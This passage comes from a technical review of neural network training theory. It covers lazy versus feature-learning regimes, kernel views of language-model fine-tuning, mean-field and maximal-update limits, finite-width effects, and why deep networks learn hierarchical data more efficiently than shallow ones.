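With c = 1/√N, both terms vanish as the network widens. With c = 1/N, the second term stays at 1, and the weights must move by an order-one amount however wide the network is. This scaling leads to the mean-field limit, in which features do change. In an experiment with a three-neuron ReLU teacher and 100-dimensional inputs, test error rose with width under 1/√N but stayed close to zero under 1/N.

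In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) extended this to networks with several hidden layers. They kept the factor 1/√N, multiplied the output by a number α, and varied α over 11 orders of magnitude. The product α√N determined whether training was lazy. A network of width 100 with α = 1 should therefore be about as lazy as one of width 10,000 with α = 0.1. Most of their experiments used a smooth approximation to ReLU. With ReLU, they found an intermediate regime in which the kernel's relative change shrinks only as 1/√α.

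### What a fixed kernel costs

Since the kernel is fixed before training, the features can't adapt to the labels. An infinitely wide lazy network has the same features whether we train it to recognise shapes or colours. Helias and colleagues note a similar limitation in the Gaussian-process limit, a related theory of wide networks.

This is why the kernel needs about d² examples to learn XOR on two of d coordinates, while Glasgow's trained network needs only about d. The kernel depends only on the angle between inputs, so all products of two coordinates have the same eigenvalue, and the kernel can't learn the relevant product faster than the others. For this reason, Simon and colleagues call the sample sizes predicted by linearised networks "overly pessimistic".

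Lazy training can also do much worse than normal training on images. Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two standard convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. With normal training, the networks classified 89.7% and 91.0% of the test images correctly. When the output was scaled up by a factor of ten million, accuracy fell to 61.7% and 56.7%. The researchers found that the neurons in these scaled networks were on for the same inputs before and after training.

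Fixed features probably explain only part of this gap. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their training images, because some patterns of error shrink extremely slowly. Other methods that don't learn features scored 82.3% and 84.2%, and a linearised network designed to avoid the slow patterns scored 77.4%. The best of these scores is still 5.5 points below that of the normally trained VGG-11.

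Lazy training sometimes works better than feature learning. Geiger and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 images at a time, after randomly dividing the classes of each dataset into two groups. Fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime on images of clothing, handwritten digits and handwritten letters, and on CIFAR-10. On the clothing images, the advantage remained when they averaged the outputs of 20 networks, so it wasn't only because lazy networks vary less between runs. Feature learning worked better for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and slightly better for a fully connected network on digits reduced to ten numbers each. The random grouping meant that the labels didn't correspond to natural categories, which may have affected the comparison.

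The amount of data matters too. In a follow-up with a convolutional network on MNIST, feature learning did better than lazy training at every dataset size. The error fell in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of examples in lazy training, and to the square root when the network learned features. At those rates, cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much data in lazy training and 100 times as much with feature learning. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, cite experiments in which neural tangent kernels did well on datasets of a few hundred examples.

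A kernel can also perform well if it comes from a network that has already learned features. When Geiger and colleagues computed the kernel at the end of training and used it to learn the task again, its test error was essentially the same as the network's.

### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a new task. The pretrained weights already encode useful features, so small changes may be enough. Malladi and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa-base, a language model that is small by today's standards, on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank question, like those in the model's pretraining, and compared fine-tuning with the fixed kernel of the pretrained model.

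The kernel came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. With 16 examples per class, it classified the sentiment of film reviews with 88.3% accuracy, against 89.0% for fine-tuning. When classifying questions by type, it reached only 56.0%, against 80.3%. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the prompt for that task, a single colon, gave the model too little information about what to do. More generally, removing the prompt could widen the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning from 3 percentage points to 16.

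A kernel can match the accuracy of fine-tuning even if fine-tuning isn't lazy, so they also checked the training process. Eight tasks consistently passed, but the criteria were loose. The linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel counted as fixed if its average relative change was below 2.

Similar evidence exists for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a low-rank change to each weight matrix. Malladi and colleagues proved that LoRA leaves the kernel nearly unchanged if the rank is high enough. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) also treats the linear approximation as empirically supported for pretrained language models.

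Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, point out that fine-tuning isn't always close to linear and propose making it so by adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the pretrained weights. With this penalty, their bound on how far the weights can move never exceeds a constant divided by λ, whereas it would otherwise keep growing with training time. A larger λ keeps the model closer to the pretrained weights, where the linear approximation is better, but if λ is too large, the model can't adapt enough and performs worse on the new task.

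## Can an infinitely wide network that learns features stand in for a finite one?

Features can still change during training at infinite width. In a one-hidden-layer network, replacing the output factor 1/√N with 1/N makes the features change by about the same amount at every width N. Training still becomes simpler as N grows, because a smooth distribution can replace the individual neurons. How much we can learn about finite networks from this limit depends on how closely they follow it and for how long.

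### Why the features move

With the new factor, the network is

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ vᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x).

The initial output is now only about 1/√N. To fit labels of order one, the average term has to change by an order-one amount, so the weight movements of size 1/√N that are enough in the lazy limit are too small here.

The factor also shrinks each neuron's gradient, so theorists multiply the learning rate by N. Each neuron then follows the same training equations as in a network without an output factor, and N no longer appears in them.

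A case with one training example shows how the factors 1/N and 1/√N differ. Let the input and label both be 1. All input weights start at 1. Half of the output weights start at 1 and the other half at −1, so the initial output is zero. During training, the input weights paired with positive output weights grow to e^s and the others shrink to e^(−s), where s increases from zero. With the factor 1/N, the output is sinh(2s), which reaches 1 at s = 0.44. The growing input weights therefore increase by 55% and the shrinking ones decrease by 36%, at any width. With the factor 1/√N, the output is √N sinh(2s), so the weights change by only about 5% for N = 100 and 0.5% for N = 10,000.

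### Neurons as a gas

The output is an average over neurons, so their order doesn't matter, and the network's function depends only on how the neurons are distributed over the possible values of (v, w). Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, compare the neurons to the particles of a gas. When there are very many, one can track their density, ρ, instead of each one individually.

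Every neuron moves downhill on the same landscape,

Ψ(v, w) = −average of r(x) v max(0, w·x).

The landscape is low wherever a neuron's output would reduce the remaining error, and its slopes give the training equations for v and w. Neurons move but never appear or vanish, so the density obeys

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ).

The error r(x) depends on ρ, so the landscape changes as the neurons move. This is the mean-field limit, in which each neuron responds to the others only through their combined output. Mathematicians call the equation a Wasserstein gradient flow, which is gradient descent on the loss in the space of distributions. The distance between two distributions in this space measures how far neurons would have to travel to turn one into the other.

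The density can have symmetries that no finite set of neurons has. Mei and colleagues used this on a task with two classes of Gaussian inputs that differ only in their variance along 60 of 320 directions. Rotating the inputs within those 60 directions, or within the other 260, leaves their distribution unchanged. The density therefore depends on only four numbers per neuron instead of the neuron's 322 weights: the output weight, the bias, and the lengths of the input weight vector inside and outside the 60 directions. The loss predicted by the four-variable equation closely matched that of a network with 800 ReLU neurons, including its long plateaus.

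### Why training can reach the global minimum

The loss is convex in the density, so the loss of a blend of two distributions is never higher than the same blend of their losses. Gradient descent can still fail, because it moves neurons continuously and they can't jump from one region to another. If they occupy two separate regions and none of them crosses the gap, the share in each region stays the same, even if moving neurons across would reduce the loss.

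Training can therefore get stuck. Mei and colleagues constructed an example using an activation function that falls before it rises, in which two networks with different initial weight scales reached very different losses. The density equation predicted both outcomes, so the limit can describe failed training as well as successful training.

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, found conditions that rule out such failures. Their argument relies on a property of ReLU neurons: doubling both v and w multiplies the neuron's output by four, and so multiplies Ψ by four. For a neuron of size s pointing in direction u in the space of all its weights, Ψ equals s²Ψ(u), and its size changes at the rate

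ds/dt = −2sΨ(u).

If the loss is above its global minimum, convexity implies that Ψ(u) is negative for some direction u. Any neurons close to u grow exponentially and change the output, so training can't settle above the minimum as long as such neurons exist. An infinite population can cover all directions at the start, and because neurons move continuously, training can't leave any direction uncovered. The population includes neurons with both output signs, so it can't get stuck the way two neurons with the same sign can.

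The theorem shows that if training converges, the limit is a global minimum, but it doesn't bound the training time or the number of neurons. It also doesn't cover ordinary ReLU training, because the jump in the ReLU's slope violates the theorem's smoothness conditions. Chizat and Bach proved a version for a modified network that can express the same functions. In this network, each input weight is the signed square of a trainable number, and the output signs never change.

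In practice, a few extra neurons may be enough. Chizat and Bach trained ordinary ReLU networks to match a teacher with four neurons. The run with five student neurons failed, while the runs with 10 and 100 succeeded.

Mei and colleagues instead used gradient descent with weight decay (which pulls every weight towards zero) and random noise, which lets neurons spread into regions they would otherwise never reach. They proved that this training gets close to the global minimum in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the width. However, the time can grow exponentially with the number of weights per neuron, and the proof doesn't cover ReLU because it requires an activation function that is smooth and bounded, and ReLU is neither.

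### Extending the limit to deep networks

Scaling every layer by 1/N works poorly in a deep network. A neuron in the second hidden layer receives the average of N terms with random signs, which has a size of only about 1/√N. According to *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021), the initial preactivations in every layer after the first tend to zero as the width grows, although under suitable conditions all layers still learn features after the first gradient step.

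Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, looked for a better choice among networks whose multiplier, initial weight scale and learning rate are all powers of the width. They divided these networks into those that learn features at infinite width and those that reduce to a kernel method. The standard setup belongs to the second group, so it too stops learning features at infinite width.

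Their solution, the maximal update parameterisation (μP), relies on the difference between random sums and aligned ones. A hidden weight matrix starts with random entries of size 1/√N. Multiplying them by N activations of order one gives preactivations of order one, because the random terms partly cancel. The change from a gradient step is aligned with the activations, so its N contributions to a preactivation add up instead of cancelling. Changes of size 1/N in the entries are therefore enough to change the preactivation by an order-one amount. For N = 10,000, the initial entries are about 0.01 and the changes about 0.0001. Each weight changes by only about 1%, but the features change substantially.

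This scaling is maximal because every layer learns features, and any larger scaling would make the preactivations, or their changes, grow without limit as the network widens. Yang and Hu tested the infinite-width limit on Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word, and on few-shot learning, in which a model must handle a new task from a few examples. They concluded that the limit is a good model of feature learning. The scaling is also useful in practice because, as Simon and colleagues note, theory now helps practitioners tune settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one.

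### What has to be solved

The infinite-width limit of a deep network needs more than one density because each layer's inputs are features that change during training. In 2022, Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan described training in this limit with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics. For each layer, the theory tracks the average product of the activations for input x at time t and input x′ at time t′, and a similar average for the gradients. At infinite width, these averages, called kernels, don't depend on the particular random weights the network starts with, and the neurons in a layer behave like independent samples from a single random process.

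The theory's equations are hard to solve because the process depends on the kernels, which are themselves averages over the process. To find a self-consistent solution, one usually guesses the kernels, simulates many sample neurons, recomputes the kernels and repeats until they stop changing. With 100 training examples and 1,000 time steps, each kernel is a table of 100,000 by 100,000 numbers, so solving the equations can take more computation than training a moderately sized network.

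Mean-field theories also don't track individual neurons. They can show specialisation, because the density of neurons can split into groups that respond to different features, but they can't predict which neuron joins which group. A deterministic limit can't give the probability of success either, because an infinitely wide network with a given initial distribution has only one outcome. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the students succeeded in some runs and got stuck in others.

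### Infinitely many neurons, finitely many features

The neurons of an infinitely wide network can end up computing only finitely many different features. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) call this effective width collapse. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, they proved it for one-hidden-layer networks with biases, trained on a finite dataset with weight decay and a little random noise. As the noise tends to zero, the input weights and biases line up along a finite number of directions. Neurons that share a direction can be merged into one, so a finite network computes the same function.

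The cones that make small ReLU networks hard to analyse explain why. Let u = (w, b) be a neuron's input weights and bias, and let D be the average of r(x)(x, 1) over all the data, counting only examples for which the neuron is on. Inside a cone, the neuron is on for the same examples, so D doesn't depend on u. With weight decay of strength λ, the neuron's landscape is

Ψ = −v D·u + ½λ(v² + |u|²).

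The best output weight for a given u is v = D·u/λ, which leaves

Ψ = ½λ(|u|² − (D·u)²/λ²).

If this quantity is negative anywhere, neurons there grow and reduce the error, so training isn't finished. Once training is finished, and if there is no noise, neurons with nonzero weights can remain only where the quantity is exactly zero. Within each cone, it can be zero along at most one direction. It can't be zero in the cone where the neuron is off for every example, because weight decay is the only force there.

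Directions on the boundaries between cones complicate the count, but Liang and colleagues proved that there are at most 2P − 1 directions in total, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups, one of which may be empty. They also proved that no two directions produce the same pattern of on, off and exactly at threshold across the training inputs.

The bound is often far too large to be informative. For inputs in general position, it is 91 for 10 points in two dimensions, 9,901 for 100 points in two dimensions, and about 35 trillion for 100 points in ten dimensions. In an experiment with 1,000 neurons and two-dimensional inputs, the weights aligned along only a few directions, which suggests that the collapse is much stronger in practice.

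Liang and colleagues couldn't apply the existing mean-field theorem directly to ReLU, so they replaced ReLU with a smooth, bounded function. They used log(1 + e^(τz))/τ, which approaches max(0, z) as τ grows, and modified it to level off above a large value set by a second parameter, m. The proof takes the width to infinity first, then the training time, then τ, and finally removes the cap and the noise together. Whether that last limit exists is an open question. The theorem describes any solution that a suitable sequence approaches, and its claim about directions requires the assumption that the distribution of neurons converges.

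Earlier proofs of width collapse mostly assumed special data, such as orthogonal training inputs, and typically also assumed small initial weights. Liang and colleagues assume neither, but they require infinite width and describe only the end of training, so their result can't predict when the directions form or in what order.

### How closely finite networks follow the limit

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas et al., 2023) compares networks of different widths on images and text. On CIFAR-5m, a large set of small images, networks of realistic width had the same loss curves throughout training and made the same predictions on individual test examples. The matching predictions are stronger evidence that the networks are alike than the matching losses, since two networks can have equal losses and make different mistakes.

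The networks' internal representations and preactivation distributions were also consistent across large widths. Their behaviour at the edge of stability, where the curvature of the loss rises until gradient descent is only just stable, was consistent too.

On two harder tasks, ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and language modelling, networks of different widths agreed early in training and then diverged. Vyas and colleagues identified two causes. The first is that the output varies with the random initial weights, with a variance inversely proportional to the width. Averaging the outputs of several networks removes this variance. The second is a bias that remains after averaging, since an ensemble of narrow networks performed worse than a single wide one.

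Averaging can't replace width. Suppose a network of width N has a random error of size 1/√N and a systematic error of B/N. Averaging four networks of width 100 halves the random error, from 0.1 to 0.05, but leaves the systematic error at B/100. A single network of width 400 has the same random error of 0.05 and a systematic error of only B/400. The systematic error means that narrow networks learn something different from wide ones on average, in addition to being noisier.

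Theory also suggests that the limit should become less accurate over time. Mei and colleagues bounded the difference between a finite network and the density equation. Ignoring logarithms and assuming small training steps, the bound is proportional to

e^(CT) √(D/N),

where T is the training time, D is the number of weights per neuron and C is a constant that depends on the problem. For a fixed time, 100 times as many neurons reduce the bound to a tenth. But if C = 1, each extra unit of time requires about 7.4 times as many neurons to keep the bound the same. This is a worst case, and many networks may do better. Mei and colleagues don't expect to improve it in general, because their setting includes unstable training.

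Saddles can make finite networks diverge from their infinite-width limit. Suppose that symmetry holds an infinitely wide network exactly at a saddle, while a network of width N starts about 1/√N away from it. If this deviation grows as e^t, it reaches order one after a time of ½ ln N, so squaring the width only doubles the time. For example, the time is 4.6 for N = 10,000 and 9.2 for N = 100 million. The infinite network never leaves the saddle, so the limit can match a finite network's early plateau but miss everything that follows.

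### Letting width and data grow together

An infinite-width limit with a fixed dataset size describes a network with far more neurons than examples. The width and the dataset can instead grow in proportion. Under the 1/√N scaling, this can restore the feature learning that disappears when only the width grows.

Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2024), in *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks*, derived exact formulas that show how. Bayesian learning starts from a distribution of random weights and makes the settings that fit the data more probable, rather than following gradient descent. Helias and colleagues point out that Bayesian learning is equivalent to training with a certain kind of noise until the weights reach equilibrium.

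The simplest case is a linear network with one hidden layer and one output,

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ vᵢ wᵢ·x,

with standard normal weights. For given output weights, f is Gaussian, and the covariance between its values at x and x′ is Q x·x′, where Q is the average of vᵢ². So the hidden layer's width affects the function only through the random number Q. Before training, Q is 1 on average and varies by about 14% when N = 100 and 1.4% when N = 10,000.

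The labels can pull Q away from 1. Let s be the mean square of the labels relative to what the network would produce with Q = 1, and let α be the number of examples divided by the width. For large networks that fit the labels exactly, a short calculation gives the most probable Q as the positive solution of

Q² − (1 − α)Q − αs = 0.

When s = 4, Q is 1.03 with a hundred neurons per example, 1.23 with ten, and 2 with one. If the width goes to infinity while the dataset stays fixed, α becomes zero and Q becomes exactly 1, whatever the labels are.

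This is very limited feature learning, since Q changes only the overall scale of the similarities between inputs. This scale doesn't affect the average prediction of a network that fits its labels exactly. But with several outputs, Q becomes a matrix and can treat combinations of outputs differently. Bassetti and colleagues also analysed an infinite-width limit with a different output scaling, in which these matrices settle at values that depend on the training inputs and labels.

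For nonlinear networks, theorists rely on approximations. Helias and colleagues distinguish two kinds. The first expands around the infinite-width solution and treats the effects of finite width as small corrections. The second solves self-consistent equations without assuming that the corrections are small. Their notes explain two versions of the second kind, one in which the data only rescale the kernel and a more flexible one in which the kernel can change shape. Both versions describe the end of training, so they can't predict the order in which a network learns its features.

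Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, followed actual gradient steps, but only two. They let the width, the number of examples and the input dimension grow in proportion. After one step, the first-layer weights are approximately the initial random matrix plus a single learned direction, and the network can benefit only if the target has a linear part. If the two steps have sizes N^a and N^b, with both exponents below ½, the second step adds b/(½ − a) directions, rounded down. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.45, this gives four directions, and with a = b = 0.2 it gives none.

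With suitable step sizes, a network that reuses its training examples for the second step can learn directions that have no linear correlation with the label, which it can't do with fresh examples. Dandi and colleagues had already found this advantage in much narrower networks, so the new result shows that it doesn't depend on having few neurons. The new analysis uses polynomial activations for simplicity and trains only the first layer.

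Whether features appear suddenly or gradually can depend on the ratio between the numbers that go to infinity. Afanah and Rosenow (2025), in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, studied student and teacher networks whose output is proportional to the sum of their ReLU neurons' outputs. When these networks are wide, the overlaps between individual neurons outnumber the weights, so they replaced the overlaps with three averages. One is based on the squared overlaps between student and teacher neurons. With 100 neurons in each network, it is about 0.01 if every student neuron resembles all teacher neurons equally and 1 if each student neuron has matched one teacher neuron.

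When the teacher has far fewer neurons than the input has dimensions, the student specialises abruptly once there is enough data. The threshold is about 2π on a scale proportional to the number of examples per weight. When the teacher's width is a substantial fraction of the input dimension, such as a tenth, the transition disappears and the error falls smoothly. Even among large networks, then, whether specialisation is sudden depends on how the teacher's width compares with the input dimension.

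These results rely on strong approximations that are exact only for very noisy training and become inaccurate once the student has largely specialised. Like the Bayesian theories, they describe equilibrium for a given amount of data but not how the weights change during training.

Simon and colleagues note that some pairs of limits give the same answer in either order if the network is parameterised sensibly, while others depend on the ratio between the growing quantities. A network with infinitely many weights can fit a fixed dataset perfectly, so it is a poor model of scaling laws, the regular improvements in loss as models and datasets grow. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of computation increase the data along with the number of weights, and Simon and colleagues think a theory of this will probably need a joint limit too.

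### The discretization hypothesis

Many theorists believe that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis. This is like solving a differential equation on a grid, where a finer grid brings the answer closer to the true solution. Width and depth would correspond to the fineness of the grid, and the learning rate, batch size and dataset size might play similar roles.

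They say the hypothesis amounts to the claim that making a network finite typically worsens its performance but saves data, time, memory and computation. Evidence that finite size brings a general benefit that nothing else can provide would refute it. The hypothesis is consistent with the results of Vyas and colleagues, who found that narrow networks did worse even after averaging, and of Huang and colleagues, who found that student networks got stuck less often when they had extra neurons.

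However, the proposed test could hardly refute the hypothesis. For example, a narrow layer might improve predictions by preventing a network from fitting noise, but that wouldn't refute the hypothesis if weight decay in a wide network had the same effect. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it. A precise version would have to specify which infinite model the finite network approximates, because the lazy limit, the maximal update limit and the various proportional limits make different predictions about the features.

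Bassetti and colleagues put more weight on the differences, arguing that finite networks show complex behaviour that infinite-width theories don't capture, and that explaining it requires a theory that doesn't rely on large sizes. Both views could be right, since a finite network could come close to its limit in loss, which is what the hypothesis is about, while its individual features depend on random fluctuations that vanish at infinite width.

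## Why is one hidden layer easier than several?

Most theories that track individual neurons at finite width assume a single hidden layer. In such a network, the other neurons affect a neuron's training only through the network's output. But the network can't build features out of other features.

### Neurons that interact only through the error

The output of a one-hidden-layer network is a sum with one term per neuron, vᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x). The gate of neuron i depends only on that neuron's weights and the raw input, and training never changes the input. Kunin and colleagues point out that the neurons interact only through the error r(x), so if we knew this error on every example at every moment, we could work out each neuron's path separately.

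This helps most when the weights start very small. Each neuron then moves almost independently of the others, with the label y as its error, as in the first phase of Glasgow's proof. Doubling all of a neuron's weights doubles the speed at which they change, so its direction turns at the same rate whatever its size. Smaller neurons take longer to grow, so if the weights start small enough, the neurons finish turning before any of them is large enough to affect the output.

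Hartmut Maennel, Olivier Bousquet and Sylvain Gelly described this early alignment in 2018. During it, a neuron with a positive output weight turns so as to increase

G(w) = average of y max(0, w·x),

and a neuron with a negative output weight turns so as to decrease it. The neurons approach directions in which the force on w is parallel to w, which Boursier and Flammarion call extremal vectors. They cite arguments that typical learning problems have only a few, so neurons that start in all directions end up in a handful of groups.

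In one simple case, the training data are two examples, (1, 0) with label 3 and (0, 1) with label −1. Neurons with positive output weights that are on for (1, 0) line up with it, and neurons with negative output weights that are on for (0, 1) line up with (0, 1). The remaining neurons, about half of the total, die. For instance, a neuron with a positive output weight that is on only for (0, 1) moves away from that example until it is off for both, and then it never moves again.

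*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Vidal and Mallada, 2023) shows the same pattern in a network of 50 neurons with two-dimensional inputs. The neurons either gathered around two directions or died, and then the loss dropped sharply twice.

### Alternating Gradient Flows

Kunin and colleagues turned this picture into a method, Alternating Gradient Flows (AGF), that covers the whole of training. At any moment, some neurons are dormant, with weights close to zero, and the others are active. The utility of a dormant neuron is

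U = average of r(x) v max(0, w·x),

calculated after scaling the neuron's weights to length 1. It measures how well the neuron's output matches the remaining error. It is the mean-field landscape Ψ with the sign reversed, so the neuron's size grows at the rate 2U times its current size.

AGF alternates between two steps:

1. Each dormant neuron turns to increase its own utility while the error stays fixed. The method adds up each neuron's utility over time to find out which neuron will reach size 1 first, and when. That neuron becomes active.
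2. The active neurons together reduce the loss until it stops falling. What they leave unexplained is the new error, which changes the utilities of the dormant neurons.

In the example with two data points, a neuron aligned with (1, 0) has a utility of 0.75, and one aligned with (0, 1) has a utility of 0.25. If both start with size 0.001 and we ignore the time they spend turning, they become active at times ln(1000)/1.5 ≈ 4.6 and ln(1000)/0.5 ≈ 13.8. The loss drops from 2.5 to 0.25 and then to zero. A starting size of one millionth would double both times but leave the order and the loss levels unchanged.

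Both steps of the method rely on there being a single hidden layer. Removing the dormant neurons doesn't change the active ones, so at any point where the active neurons have stopped moving, the whole network has stopped too. The other neurons affect a dormant neuron only through the error.

AGF doesn't remove the difficulty of gate switching. For ReLU networks, Kunin and colleagues ran both steps numerically. They obtained formulas for simpler activations, including a network with squared activations that learns addition modulo p, which is like adding hours on a clock with p hours. Each number is represented by a shifted copy of a template, and the network learns the template one wave at a time, strongest first. In an experiment with three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, the theory predicts that the loss falls to 24% of its initial value, then to 5%, then to zero. The simulated network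 learned the waves in the predicted order. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) applies AGF to a broader family of algebraic tasks.

On real images, AGF works well only for narrow networks. Kunin and colleagues trained ReLU networks of different widths on part of CIFAR-10, starting from extremely small weights. With few neurons, the loss fell in steps, which AGF predicted closely. With many neurons, several became active in close succession, so the loss fell smoothly and AGF's predictions were less accurate. AGF also misses some plateaus in teacher-student settings, where the whole population of neurons changes its behaviour together. The proof that AGF matches gradient flow covers only diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights.

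### What a second hidden layer changes

With two hidden layers, the network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ max(0, Σᵢ Vⱼᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x)).

Let hⱼ(x) be the gate of neuron j in the second hidden layer. The training equation for a first-layer neuron becomes

dwᵢ/dt = average of r(x) cᵢ(x) gᵢ(x) x, where cᵢ(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ hⱼ(x) Vⱼᵢ.

With two hidden layers, the factor cᵢ(x) differs between examples because it depends on which second-layer neurons are on. In a one-hidden-layer network, this factor is just the number vᵢ, which is the same for every example. Whether a second-layer neuron is on depends on every first-layer neuron, so in the deeper network the first-layer neurons affect each other even if the error stays fixed.

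The second layer's gates can also switch when its own weights stay the same. Suppose a second-layer neuron has the preactivation max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂), which is −1 for the input (1, 2), so the neuron is off. If training triples the first-layer weight on x₁, the preactivation becomes 3 − 2 = 1 and the neuron switches on. With one hidden layer, the data fix the boundaries between cones in weight space, but with two, the second layer's boundaries move throughout training as the first layer's weights change.

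Assuming Gaussian inputs helps much less, too, because the second layer's inputs aren't Gaussian. If two perpendicular first-layer neurons feed a second-layer neuron with weights of 1, its preactivation is never negative and is exactly zero for a quarter of all inputs. Its distribution changes as the first layer learns, and the overlaps between weight vectors in each layer no longer describe it. (Deep mean-field theory gets round this by averaging over infinitely many neurons per layer.)

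Early alignment illustrates how much harder the problem is with several hidden layers. The review *Compressive Sensing* (August 2026) describes extending the theory of early alignment to ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer as "widely open".

### What a single hidden layer can't do cheaply

A one-hidden-layer network can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough, but it may need far more neurons than a deep one. Consider a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1. Two ReLU neurons with biases can compute it:

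t(z) = 2 max(0, z) − 4 max(0, z − ½).

Applying t ten times in a row gives a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. A deep network can compute this zigzag with ten hidden layers of two neurons each. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 neurons, because each neuron adds at most one kink.

Such results are called depth separations. Ren and colleagues note that Matus Telgarsky's well-known 2016 result relies on extreme oscillations like these. It also concerns only what networks can represent, so it doesn't show that training would find the deep solution. The separations that involve training compare only one hidden layer with two.

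Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, proposed a task that is closer to the structure of language and images, the Random Hierarchy Model. It generates each input from its label:

- The label is replaced by a group of s symbols, which the model picks from m groups that all stand for that label.
- Each of these symbols is replaced in the same way by s lower-level symbols, again with m options.
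- After L rounds, the input is a string of s^L symbols.

The substitution rules are drawn at random once and stay fixed. Groups that stand for the same symbol are synonyms. No group stands for two different symbols, so the input always determines the label. The training data contain only the final strings and their labels.

A network can solve the task by working backwards. If it learns which groups at the bottom are synonyms, it can replace each group with a single symbol, which shortens the string by a factor of s. Repeating this L times gives the label. The conjecture is that a deep network needs about m^L examples and a shallow one about m^(s^L). For m = 2 and s = 2, constants aside, this gives:

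| Levels L | Symbols in the input | Examples, deep network | Examples, shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |

The figure for the shallow network means that it would have to see a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs. Generating a string with five levels takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices between two options, so there are 2³¹ strings per label and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, for the two labels together.

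In the experiments, deep networks needed about m^L examples per class. For eight classes with m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, that is 4,096 examples out of 16.8 million possible inputs. These numbers only illustrate the scaling, since the formula for deep networks is meant for large m. Networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs, although the reported test used only two levels. Deep networks in the lazy regime did no better than this scaling, even when their architecture matched the hierarchy, so depth helps here only when combined with feature learning.

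Cagnetta and colleagues also measured how much a hidden layer's activations changed when they swapped synonyms in the input. The activations stopped changing once the network had about as many training examples as it needed to learn the task. This is evidence that the networks identify the synonyms, which a low test error alone would not show.

### A proof for the deep half

Ren and colleagues proved that a deep network can learn the task from about m^L examples, up to lower-order factors. No one has proved that shallow networks need m^(s^L) examples, so the separation between deep and shallow networks is still a conjecture.

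Their proof uses the fact that the probability of each label, given the group of s symbols at the start of the string, is the same for two groups that are synonyms. For random rules, it usually differs between groups that aren't. At the bottom level the difference is about m^(−L/2), which is 0.18 for m = 2 and L = 5. Estimates from N examples have errors of roughly 1/√N, so detecting the difference takes about m^L examples.

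The network learns these probabilities from the bottom up. Each layer uses ridge regression to learn to predict the label from the first group alone. Its output for a group is approximately the list of label probabilities, so synonyms get nearly identical outputs. The next layer does the same with groups of these outputs. Each level needs 1/m as many examples as the one below. For m = 2 and L = 5, the total number of examples is proportional to 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 62, so finding synonyms in the raw input takes about half of the data.

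The theorem avoids all four of the usual assumptions, but it makes concessions elsewhere:

- The layers train one at a time, and each ignores the layers above it. Training a layer is then a convex problem, and its inputs stay fixed while it learns.
- The network's design uses the branching factor s, so the network knows in advance which symbols belong together.
- Random Fourier features, which are cosines and sines of random weighted sums, take the place of ReLUs. They give nearly perpendicular features to any two different groups, while small errors in the outputs of the layer below barely change a group's features.
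- The width only has to be polynomial in m^L and the other parameters, with no stated exponent, so it could be far larger than in practical networks.

The first concession removes most of the difficulty of analyzing several layers. Gradient descent normally trains all the layers at once, so the features that the upper layers receive from the lower ones keep changing during training.

The proof also requires every level of the hierarchy to be correlated with the label, which isn't true of all hierarchies. Suppose the label is the product of 32 coin flips, each +1 or −1. A five-level hierarchy can compute it by multiplying two numbers at each step. But any 31 of the flips carry no information about the label, so a layer that takes only the first pair as input gets no training signal from it.

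### Supplying the intermediate features as labels

Another way to handle such cases is to label the intermediate steps. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) assumes that every training example comes with all the labels that apply to it, from simple to complex. A picture of a car, for example, would also have labels for its wheels, windows and curved lines. The simplest labels are simple functions of the input, and the others are simple functions of lower-level labels. The algorithm doesn't know which labels belong to which level.

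Daniely proved that layer-by-layer training of a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the previous one, learns all the labels efficiently. Once the network predicts the simple labels correctly, further layers make those predictions more reliable, until the network can use them to learn the next level of labels. The result covers functions that need very deep circuits, whereas earlier theorems of this kind covered only functions that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute. It also holds for any distribution of inputs.

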